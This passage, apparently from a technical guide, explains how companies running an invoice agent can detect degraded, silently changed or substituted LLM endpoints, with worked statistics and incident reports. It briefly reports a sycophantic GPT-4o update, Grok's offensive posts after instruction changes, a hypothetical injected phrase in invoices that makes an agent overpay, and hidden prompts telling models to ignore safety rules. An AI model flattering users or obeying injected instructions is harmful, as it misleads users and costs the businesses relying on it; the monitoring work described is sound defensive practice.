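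The compiler fault was even harder to diagnose. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they had added a workaround. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault that depended on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

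Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small canary groups first, but none of this caught the three bugs in time. Anthropic blames noisy evaluations that missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month.

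The invoice company can use the equation for a run of clean tests to find how many independent canaries it needs for a 95% chance that at least one is misrouted, replacing the failure rate with the misrouted share. If the share is 0.8%, it needs 373 canaries, which take about a day and a half at ten an hour. At 16%, it needs only 18. Sticky routing can make the number needed much larger, since 373 messages in one conversation might all go to the same server. Each canary should therefore start a new conversation, and the company should use more than one account if its contract allows.

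Even then, a misrouted canary may pass. Suppose canaries pass 90% of the time on the right servers and 70% of the time on the wrong ones. When few requests are misrouted, the overall pass rate barely drops. The last column of the table shows how many canaries the company would need for a 90% chance of detecting this drop, assuming a 5% false alarm rate and an exactly known baseline.

| Share misrouted | Canaries for a 95% chance that one is misrouted | Overall pass rate | Canaries needed to notice the fall |
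|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 373 | 89.8% | 300,000 |
| 16% | 18 | 86.8% | 840 |
| 100% | 1 | 70.0% | 29 |

At ten canaries an hour, running 300,000 would take almost three and a half years. Even 840 would take three and a half days, and the routing error was at its worst for only an hour. Canaries run at this rate can quickly reveal a serious decline that affects every request, but they are nearly useless for detecting one that affects a small share of requests.

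The company would need fewer canaries if faults had more distinctive symptoms. If a test always passed on the right servers and always failed on the wrong ones, 373 canaries would be enough. The second bug nearly allows such a test, because a Thai character in an English note about an invoice is almost certainly a fault. The company can check for unexpected characters in the canaries and in all 2,000 real answers a day. Anthropic has since added a similar check to its deployment process.

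The incident also shows why canaries have to go through the same service as the production agent. On Amazon Bedrock, another service that sells access to Claude, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. A company that bought the model from Anthropic but tested it on Vertex would have learned almost nothing about whether its own agent's requests were being misrouted.

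Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. A provider is much better placed to do this than a customer, because it can test each group of servers directly instead of waiting to be routed to a bad one, and it can run far more tests.

### Product changes in April 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse at coding. This time Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in its products and found that the API was unaffected.

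On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking periods made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7. On March 26, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, which it withdrew on April 20.

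Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from the instruction, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation, one showed a 3% drop. The idle-session bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the company's own use of the product, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it. Users had more evidence than they may have realized. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. The symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic identified, although the company's account doesn't confirm everything in the analysis.

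Canaries that called the API directly would have shown no decline, which would have been accurate for an agent that also called the API directly. But the changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a software kit for building agents. If a company had built its invoice agent with the kit, the agent could have gotten worse while those canary results stayed the same. Such a company needs canaries that run through the kit, and it should record the kit's version with every result.

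Short test sessions would still have missed the second fault, so if the invoice agent sometimes waits two hours for a clerk's reply, at least one canary should too. The third change would also have been hard to detect. If it reduced the canary pass rate from 90% to 87%, the company would need about 950 canaries to notice the drop. At 240 a day, it would reach that number at about the time Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

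### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that canary results have become worse, but not why. The provider may have changed the model, or the company may have changed its own software. If a language model grades the canaries, its provider may have changed that model too. In one of Li's experiments, replacing the grading model with a newer one raised most scores slightly. A change like that could hide a real decline in the agent's performance.

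Li distinguishes changes in the grader from changes in the agent by keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already graded and regularly having the current grader rescore them. The answers never change, so if their scores shift, the grader must have changed. With 200 such answers, the method detected the switch to a newer grading model in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other, but it took about 500 items to do so. With only 50 answers, rescored less often, it detected the change in just 4 of 60 runs. Simple rules, such as comparing the ledger with the expected payment, avoid the problem where they are possible.

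Letting software change the agent in response to alarms is risky. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system that reruns a chatbot's whole test suite every day, treats any newly failing test as a sign that the model has drifted, and drafts a repaired prompt for a person to review. The daily check is sensible, but one new failure is poor evidence of drift. If a suite has 40 tests that each pass 97% of the time, at least one will fail on about 70% of days. Without the human review, the system could keep rewriting a prompt that had nothing wrong with it. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, the forecasting study, attributes most of the damage to the automatic response to alarms.

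The invoice company should start with steps that are easy to take and to reverse. It can send a fresh batch of canaries, check whether its own software has changed, and lower the agent's payment limit in the meantime so that clerks see more of the invoices. If the agent also does badly on the fresh batch, the company can run the full regression suite to find out which kinds of invoice are affected.

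## Detecting changes made by the provider

The invoice company can use canaries to detect whether its agent has started failing. But they are a slow way to detect changes by the provider, because many changes barely affect the pass rate. Cheaper and more sensitive tests check for any difference from before, regardless of whether the answers are right.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, give a definition that later work has adopted. A model has some probability of answering a prompt *x* with the text *y*. If that probability was *P*(*y*|*x*) when the company first tested the endpoint and is *Q*(*y*|*x*) now, the service is unchanged when

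$$P(y\mid x) = Q(y\mid x)$$

for every prompt and every text. Anything else counts as a change, whatever caused it.

A change in this sense need not make the model worse, and the size of the change is a poor guide to harm. Gao and colleagues compared different providers' copies of the same models on coding problems and found that the distance between the copies' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Two copies of one model each solved fewer than 10% of the problems, even though one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish.

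### What providers change

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the model behind a name stays the same but the provider delivers it differently, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model. In both cases the customer keeps using the same model name, and the response doesn't reveal the change.

In one case of product drift, on January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. It announced the change publicly, but the redirection was silent, as Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*. An integrator that missed the announcement would have unknowingly sent requests to a model it had never tested.

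A provider can also retrain a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, completed on April 25, 2025, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI didn't announce the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle. That Sunday night, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT users therefore went through three changes to GPT-4o in less than a week.

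A provider can change a model's behavior drastically by changing its instructions, without retraining it. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI blamed an employee's unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish the system prompt and require review of future changes. In July, an update to other code brought back old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok posted praise of Hitler, and the update stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

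Other changes come from the way a provider runs the model. Some providers use quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. Of the nine providers that Gao and colleagues tested in 2024, only Together AI disclosed doing so, and only Fireworks disclosed reusing stored answers for similar requests. Running a model on different hardware can also change its outputs. Leshin, Shah and colleagues noticed a change in outputs from the provider Parasail, prompting it to confirm in December 2025 that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed (*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, 2026).

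A model's refusals and reasoning can change even when its name is pinned. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares a pinned model's answers to moral questions in June and August. By August, the model had begun to refuse two veterinary questions. One component of its bias toward "yes" or "no" had halved while a related component stayed exactly the same, so a single summary score could have hidden the change.

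Integrators may also see a change where there is none. Chishti and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change in infrastructure, which is possible, but a single different result could also be due to chance.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Changes made by providers became a public controversy in 2023, when many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4's average answer to these questions shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step.

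The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the results showed a change in behavior, not a loss of capability. The paper originally tested only prime numbers. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither could tell the two apart.

The paper's current version includes 500 composites, and the March version of GPT-4 still scores 84%. This is compatible with the critics' result because they left out composites with a factor below 30, which make up about 95% of the composites in the paper's range. The March version could probably recognize composites with a small factor but not the others.

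The critics also complained that the paper counted code as a failure if the model added any text around it, without checking whether the code was correct. That is a bad measure of programming ability but a reasonable measure of whether an application would break, and the critics agreed that changes of this kind make it hard to build reliable products. However, OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, so the paper compared versions already known to be different. Detecting an unannounced change to a model whose name stays the same requires more care, because most of the time there is no change to find.

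### Comparing samples of text

Gao and colleagues' method, called model equality testing, needs only text. To compare this month's service with last month's, the company would take 25 prompts and collect ten responses to each, having saved ten from last month. If nothing has changed, an old response and a new one should be about as similar as two old ones or two new ones. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures the departure from this:

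$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k}_{\text{old, old}} + \overline{k}_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{old, new}}$$

Each term is the average similarity between pairs of responses to the same prompt. The function that scores the similarity is called a kernel.

The simplest kernel scores 1 if two responses are identical and 0 otherwise. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to an agent's choice of tool. Suppose that, on one test invoice, the invoice agent used to call the payment tool 90% of the time and pass the invoice to a clerk 10% of the time, and the split is now 60% to 40%. Two old runs match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two new runs with probability 0.52, and an old and a new run with probability 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. An integrator may prefer this version of the test because it ignores wording and compares only what the agent tries to do.

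Exact matching doesn't work for longer text, because two 50-word notes are almost never identical. Gao and colleagues instead line up two responses and count the positions where they have the same character or token. The measure is crude, since one extra word at the beginning shifts everything after it out of alignment, but it needed fewer samples than the alternatives they tried.

Small samples rarely give an MMD of exactly zero, even if the model has not changed, so the company needs to know how large a value chance alone could produce. A permutation test estimates this by pooling the old and new responses, repeatedly dividing them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculating the MMD each time. If only 10 of 1,000 random divisions give an MMD at least as large as the one between the actual old and new responses, the p-value is about 1%.

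With ten responses per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77% against quantized models and models that hide a statistical watermark in their text. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could also detect that someone had trained a model further on computer code, even though the prompts were the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. Training on one subject evidently changes a model's output on others, so a general test can detect changes unrelated to its prompts.

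In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether the outputs of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models matched those of the weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. Each test cost less than $1. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang, one of Gao's co-authors, co-founded that company, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

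### Tracking log probabilities

If an endpoint returns logprobs, the company can test it with far less text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the logprobs of up to 20 candidate tokens. The prompt doesn't need to relate to the customer's work, because retraining or compressing a model typically alters all of its weights.

Because logprobs fluctuate from one request to the next, the method compares averages. The company sends "x" ten times to set a baseline and ten times later on. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the average logprob of token *i*, and *n* tokens appear in the responses, the test statistic is the average change:

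$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|a_i^{\text{old}} - a_i^{\text{new}}\right|$$

When a token is missing from one response's list, the method assigns it the lowest logprob on that list. With only three tokens, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Old average | New average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | −0.50 | −0.55 | 0.05 |
| "Hello" | −1.20 | −1.10 | 0.10 |
| "It" | −3.00 | −3.30 | 0.30 |

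Here *S* is 0.15. The company then shuffles the 20 responses, as in model equality testing, to see how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies are trained for 1 to 512 extra steps, and others have random noise added to their weights or some weights removed. They applied it to five small open models and scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5. One of the methods was a conventional approach, comparing accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

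| Method | AUC | Smallest share of weights removed that it reliably detected | Cost per year of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 1 in 1,024 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 1 in 2 | $146 |

Model equality testing does worse on TinyChange than in its original paper because TinyChange includes much smaller changes. The test using algebra questions does surprisingly well, and the margins of error for the top two methods overlap, so the strongest argument for logprob tracking is its low price.

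The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt each hour, so collecting ten new samples would take ten hours. Collecting all ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year with logprob tracking and more than $1,400 a year with either of the other methods.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks averaged 2.2 a year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.4 a year.

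The 37 changes are only "suspected" because the researchers had no way of checking them. They name four providers that they contacted. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. False alarms are unlikely to explain many of the 37, because the detection rule was strict. The average logprob had to shift by at least 1.0, which means that a typical token became about 2.7 times more or less probable, and the shift had to be far outside the endpoint's usual fluctuations. With a threshold that high, the monitoring probably missed many smaller changes.

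### Prompts where two answers nearly tie

Since most endpoints don't return logprobs, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues looked for a test that would use only text and be almost as cheap as one based on logprobs. Their method, border input tracking, uses prompts for which the model's two highest-scoring first tokens are tied or nearly tied.

If the first token's score exceeds the second's by *d*, and no other token is close, the probability of drawing the first one at temperature *T* is

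$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose that a small change to the model raises *d* by 0.01. The table gives the probability of the first token before and after.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie (*d* goes from 0 to 0.01) | 50% to 50.2% | 50% to 99.995% |
| Clear winner (*d* goes from 1 to 1.01) | 73.1% to 73.3% | 100% to 100% |

At temperature 1, the company would need hundreds of thousands of samples to notice either change. At very low temperatures, the model picks the top token almost every time, even if its lead is tiny, so the slightest change to a tie turns an even split into a nearly certain answer. If one token already has a clear lead, the same change has no visible effect. The rate at which a token's probability *p* changes with its lead *d* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*. At a tie, this equals 1/(4*T*), which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero,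 while away from a tie the rate approaches zero.

Rounding and small fluctuations in a server's arithmetic make exact ties common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. The same fluctuations limit the method's sensitivity, because a change much smaller than the usual noise won't break the tie.

To find border inputs, the company sends thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The search misses some because even a prompt that splits evenly between two answers gets the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases. On most endpoints, the search needs fewer than 1,500 requests per border input. The company then picks five border inputs and sends each one 50 times to record how often each answer normally comes up. At each later check, it sends all five again, three times each, and compares the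 answers with that record.

Three answers are too few to judge a single prompt, since a 50–50 prompt will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of the checks even if nothing has changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged over the five prompts. For live endpoints, they also required the shift to last at least four days.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, border inputs achieved an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. The $2.20 pays for a full set of 15 requests every hour, so border inputs cost only slightly more than logprob tracking with ten.

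The search found all five border inputs on 91 of the 131 commercial endpoints tried. Chauvin and colleagues had earlier monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's redirection of the Mistral model. The redirection is useful evidence that the method works because it was confirmed by an outside source, and few changes found in live monitoring are.

All 131 endpoints cost no more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. The earlier search also found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but the method may not work on their successors. It requires a temperature near zero, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject any request that sets the temperature. It also requires access to the first token the model produces, so Chauvin and colleagues couldn't look for border inputs on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

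### Behavioral fingerprints

Leshin and colleagues take a more expensive approach that doesn't depend on logprobs or ties. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content. The collection of embeddings is the endpoint's fingerprint. The system compares two fingerprints with a statistic called energy distance:

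$$E = 2\,\overline{d}_{\text{old, new}} - \overline{d}_{\text{old, old}} - \overline{d}_{\text{new, new}}$$

This works like MMD but uses distances instead of similarities. A permutation test turns the result into a p-value, and e-values combine the evidence from successive fingerprints. When the system flags a change, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they ran themselves. When they switched to another model family, a newer version, different serving software or quantized weights, the system raised an alarm at the next fingerprint. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, the system took 18 fingerprints to raise one. They don't report a false alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how much of this sensitivity comes from a low threshold for raising alarms.

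If each request used ten input tokens and five output tokens, a fingerprint would cost about seven cents at GPT-4.1's prices. Taking one every hour would cost about $630 a year, though Stability Monitor typically takes one every few hours. After a change, the company can keep using the same prompts, but it would have to search for new border inputs because those are specific to one model. For an integrator using a closed reasoning model, Stability Monitor and model equality testing may be the only practical choices.

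### Harmless alarms and missed harm

A sensitive test will detect many changes that don't matter. One of the 37 suspected changes appears to have been a cosmetic difference in how the provider converted tokens to text, since the probabilities stayed the same. When Parasail replaced a broken machine, the change may not have made any customer's results worse.

Some endpoints are never stable enough to test in this way. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint that Leshin and colleagues took of the model Kimi K2 on the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while none did on the endpoint run by Moonshot, the company that created the model. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests over different kinds of machines. For an endpoint like that, the invoice company could collect its baseline over a week or two, so that it includes the usual variation, and require a change to exceed a minimum size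 as well as meet the p-value threshold before it triggers an alarm.

Undetected changes are a more serious problem. TinyChange tests only changes to weights, so it provides no evidence about changes to instructions or filters. An added instruction will probably affect the response to "x", because the model processes the instruction first, but a filter that blocks certain invoices won't. Small changes to weights can also go unnoticed. All the methods struggled with LoRA, a form of training that saves computing resources by adjusting a model through small added matrices, because one LoRA step changed a model's weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training.

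Like canaries, these tests can easily miss a fault that affects few requests, such as Anthropic's routing error of 2025. They can also miss gradual changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues compared each day's responses with those from the day before, so a change spread over a month might never have crossed their threshold. The company should also compare today's responses with a baseline from several months ago.

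A test that looks only at the first token can miss changes that appear later in the response. For instance, a provider might save money at busy times by making answers end sooner. Chauvin found that many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than just above it, but could not explain why. A test at zero might therefore miss a problem that occurs at the temperature the agent uses.

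Even a perfect change detector wouldn't have helped OpenAI with its sycophantic update, because OpenAI already knew that it had changed the model. It didn't know that the model had become worse, because it had no evaluation for sycophancy before release, its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Any of the methods described here might have alerted an outside customer to the new weights, but the alert would not have shown whether the model had become better or worse.

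### After an alarm

The invoice company can start with the same steps as after a canary alarm. It can repeat the test from another account, in case the first requests went to an unusual server. If the difference persists, it should read the provider's changelog, which would have explained Together AI's redirection at once.

Whatever the explanation, the company needs to rerun its regression suite, starting with the tests for forbidden actions. Rerunning the suite is a small expense at 0.86 changes a year. The company can also ask the provider what changed, but shouldn't wait for an answer.

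If the suite passes, the company can make the new responses its baseline. It should keep the old baseline too, because providers sometimes undo a change, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A match with the old responses would be good evidence that the earlier model had returned. The company should record the date of each test result as well as the model's name. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) recommends this after tracking GPT models for 18 months on one task, predicting an electrical property of materials. The models' error shifted sharply within a day when OpenAI changed an endpoint in November 2024, so earlier results no longer described the service.

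### An unannounced safety patch

Providers sometimes have a good reason not to announce a change. Suppose a researcher privately tells the provider that a certain phrase, hidden in a document, makes the model follow instructions from whoever wrote the document. A dishonest supplier could put the phrase in an invoice and make the agent overpay. The provider fixes the flaw within days and doesn't mention it, because describing it would help attackers exploit other systems with the same weakness.

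Whether the company notices depends on how the provider fixed the flaw. If it retrained the model, logprob tracking or border inputs would probably detect the new weights, if the endpoint allows these methods. If it added a filter that scans documents for the phrase, the responses to "x" and almost any other test prompt would stay the same. The company would then find out from its clerks or its canaries, and only if the filter also blocked some genuine invoices.

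Suppose the provider did retrain the model and the company gets an alarm. The agent is now safer, but the company can't see that, because it never knew about the flaw and its suite has no test for it. The suite might instead reveal a side effect. If the model now treats instructions inside documents as suspicious, it may start sending clerks any invoice that says "please use the new purchase order number below". From the suite alone, the company would conclude that the provider had made the agent slightly worse, and it might even move to another provider whose model still has the flaw.

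The company shouldn't treat an unexplained change as proof of bad faith, or a drop in its own scores as proof that the old version was better overall. It also shouldn't assume that a silent change was a safety fix, because its tests would also flag a cost-saving measure. The provider could announce that it made a safety-related change on a certain date and publish the details later, which would resolve much of this uncertainty without helping attackers. When the fix involves new weights, complete silence protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can run the same tests as a customer for a few dollars a year.

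## Checking which model is being served

An endpoint can pass tests for change even if it has served the wrong model from the start. Model substitution means serving a different model, or a cheaper variant of the same model, under the name of the one requested. Sellers have a motive to do this because, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out, smaller models and lower-precision weights cost much less to run, and the risk of getting caught has so far been low. The seller might be a reseller, a company that hosts someone else's open model, or in principle the model's own maker.

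### What counts as the same model

The invoice company has to decide what counts as a substitution before it tests anything. Suppose one reseller runs the requested model but stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This changes the weights, though the agent may handle every invoice as before. Another reseller leaves the weights alone but adds a hidden instruction to keep answers short, which may do the agent more harm even though the model hasn't been substituted.

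*The Name Is Not the Model* reports a test of 100 harmful requests on Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview, each sent by two routes in the same week. Eleven graders judged that the model gave harmful answers to 57% of the requests on one route and 12% on the other. The gap remained when both routes reported the same version string. Both may have been running the same weights behind different filters or instructions, but a safety test of one route would have been a poor guide to the other's behavior.

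A workable definition of "the same model" for the invoice company is the same weights, run at a stated precision, with no undisclosed instructions or settings. Testers who see only the model's text can't tell which part of this definition a seller has broken, because a smaller model, a hidden instruction and a changed setting all change the answers.

### Finding a trusted reference

An identity test compares the endpoint with a trusted reference. The reference can be the company's own copy of the model if the weights are public, or the maker's API if a reseller offers a closed model.

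A company that buys a closed model directly from its only seller has no trusted reference to compare it against, so it has to rely on the maker's word about which model it is getting. Some closed models are also available through several authorized clouds, and the company can then compare responses from the different services. A difference would not show which service, if any, is running the real model.

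Asking a model its name is an easy but unreliable way to check which model is being served. A model can give its name only if its training or instructions supplied one, and a model trained on text from another model may give that model's name. A reseller can also instruct any model to call itself GPT-6 Astra. Even a correct name may not identify the exact version, since a 4-bit copy of a model will probably give the same name as the original.

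### Compressed copies and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues tested several detection methods against providers that try to hide a model substitution. One method trains a classifier to recognize a model's writing. When the substitute was a compressed version of the same model, the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

They also found that statistical tests quickly lose power as the provider substitutes a smaller share of its responses. If the provider replaces a share *q* of responses, the difference between the endpoint's distribution and the genuine one is *q* times as large as under full substitution, and the MMD, the statistic that Gao and colleagues use in model equality testing, is *q*² times as large. With a tenth of the traffic substituted, the MMD is a hundredth as large, and the company needs roughly 100 times as many responses to detect the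 substitution.

A later version of the paper adds that random variation between requests makes methods based on log probabilities (logprobs) fail. Logprob tracking can still detect changes because it compares an endpoint with itself, so any constant effect of the provider's hardware and software cancels out. An identity test compares two different installations, and an honest provider's logprobs may differ from the reference because the provider uses different chips.

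Cai and colleagues conclude that software-only tests are fundamentally unreliable. Newer tests are considerably better, although they too have trouble with the subtlest substitutions.

### Ranking a response among genuine ones

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one response per prompt from the endpoint, but also needs a genuine copy of the model to run locally. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers collect one response from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy. They score each response by how predictable it is under the local copy, which ranks all possible next tokens by probability at each position. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear, so a response made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero.

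Next they find where the endpoint's response falls among the 100 local ones. If its score is higher than 70 of them, its percentile is 0.70. When the endpoint serves the same model, its response is equally likely to land anywhere, so over many prompts the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that. Sort the *n* percentiles from lowest to highest, and call the *i*-th one *r<sub>i</sub>*. If they were evenly spread, it would be *u<sub>i</sub>* = (*i* − ½)/*n*. The statistic adds up the squared gaps, plus a small constant:

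$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-u_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

For example, four prompts might have percentiles of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, whereas evenly spread percentiles would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The statistic is then 0.61, which the genuine model would reach less than 5% of the time. The endpoint's responses are less predictable to the local copy than the genuine model's would be.

Zhu and colleagues simulated sellers that substituted different shares of their responses, from none to all, and averaged the test's power across those shares. A test that could not detect substitution would average about 0.05, its false alarm rate.

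| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copies of three models | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| 8-bit copies of the same models | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Two of the models with a hidden prompt telling them to ignore their safety rules | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Both tests are close to useless for detecting 8-bit copies. That may not matter much to the invoice company if the copies handle invoices equally well, but it would matter to a customer who had paid for full precision.

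On live services, the rank-based test flagged Llama 3.2 in 96% of trials at the provider Nebius and 99% at Novita, and Gemma 2 at Nebius in 31%. Zhu and colleagues treat anything below 50% as no significant difference. That threshold is lenient, since the test flagged the same model on a different chip of their own in only 6% of trials. The rank-based test avoided one mistake made by model equality testing, which flagged Mistral on Hugging Face's service in every trial, apparently because the service dropped the space at the start of each response. With the space restored, model equality testing flagged it in 21% of trials.

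*API-TAIL* (2026) uses a local copy of the claimed model to look for partial substitution. It searches for individual responses that the claimed model would be unlikely to write at any reasonable temperature. If a tenth of the traffic goes to another model, the average hardly changes, but some of that model's responses still stand out. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% on any of 26 endpoints that served the claimed model. The test required less than $0.16 in API charges and a few minutes on a graphics processor.

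### Fingerprints from simple choices

The company can't run a local copy of a closed model, so it needs a test that compares text from two endpoints. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the numbers that models produce when asked to pick one at random. A model produces some numbers more often than others, and the most frequent numbers differ between models.

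Distributional fingerprint auditing uses five questions, each answered by choosing from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors. The auditor asks the trusted endpoint each question 1,000 times and stores the count of each answer. To audit a reseller, the auditor asks it each question 50 times, for a total of 250 requests.

Suppose the genuine model picks 7 in 700 of 1,000 answers, and the reseller's endpoint picks it in 25 of 50. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts with those expected if both endpoints had the same preferences, gives a p-value of 0.28%. The other four questions might show nothing, with p-values of 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. To combine the *J* results, the method calculates

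$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

The tangent turns a very small p-value into a very large number, so one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. In the example, *T* is about 22.6 and the combined p-value is 1.4%. Averaging the five p-values would have given 36% and hidden the discrepancy.

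Miao and colleagues tried the method on 16 models from ten families, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They substituted each model for each of the others, making 240 pairs. The test clearly distinguished the models in almost every pair, including pairs from the same family. Even for the hardest pair, in which Tencent's Hy3 replaced GLM-5.3, the average p-value was about 0.5%. They estimated that, for four of the models, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and collecting the reference cost less than $1.

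The stored fingerprints can also suggest which model was substituted. In simulations, 25 answers were enough to identify the correct model among 15 candidates 98% of the time. When a simulated reseller served half of its traffic from a substitute model, 250 answers were enough to estimate that share to within about six percentage points.

The main weakness is false alarms when settings differ. Miao and colleagues kept serving the right model but changed its configuration in up to 26 ways. After minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits, but some minor changes made the other three models fail often. After moderate changes, such as asking for answers in a particular data format, DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits. An undisclosed system prompt is a real difference that the company may want to know about, but it doesn't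 prove that the reseller is serving a cheaper model. After a failed audit, the company should ask the reseller for an explanation before accusing it.

The company should collect the reference with the same settings it uses for the audit, and collect it again whenever the maker may have changed the model. Otherwise an honest reseller that passed on the maker's update would fail the audit.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds fingerprints from facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model may repeatedly give the same wrong date for an obscure event, and another model will usually make a different mistake. The test detected all 155 substitutions tested and accepted all 16 genuine endpoints. In simulations, it detected 95% of cases in which the seller used a different model for 15% of the traffic. Once the reference fingerprint exists, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

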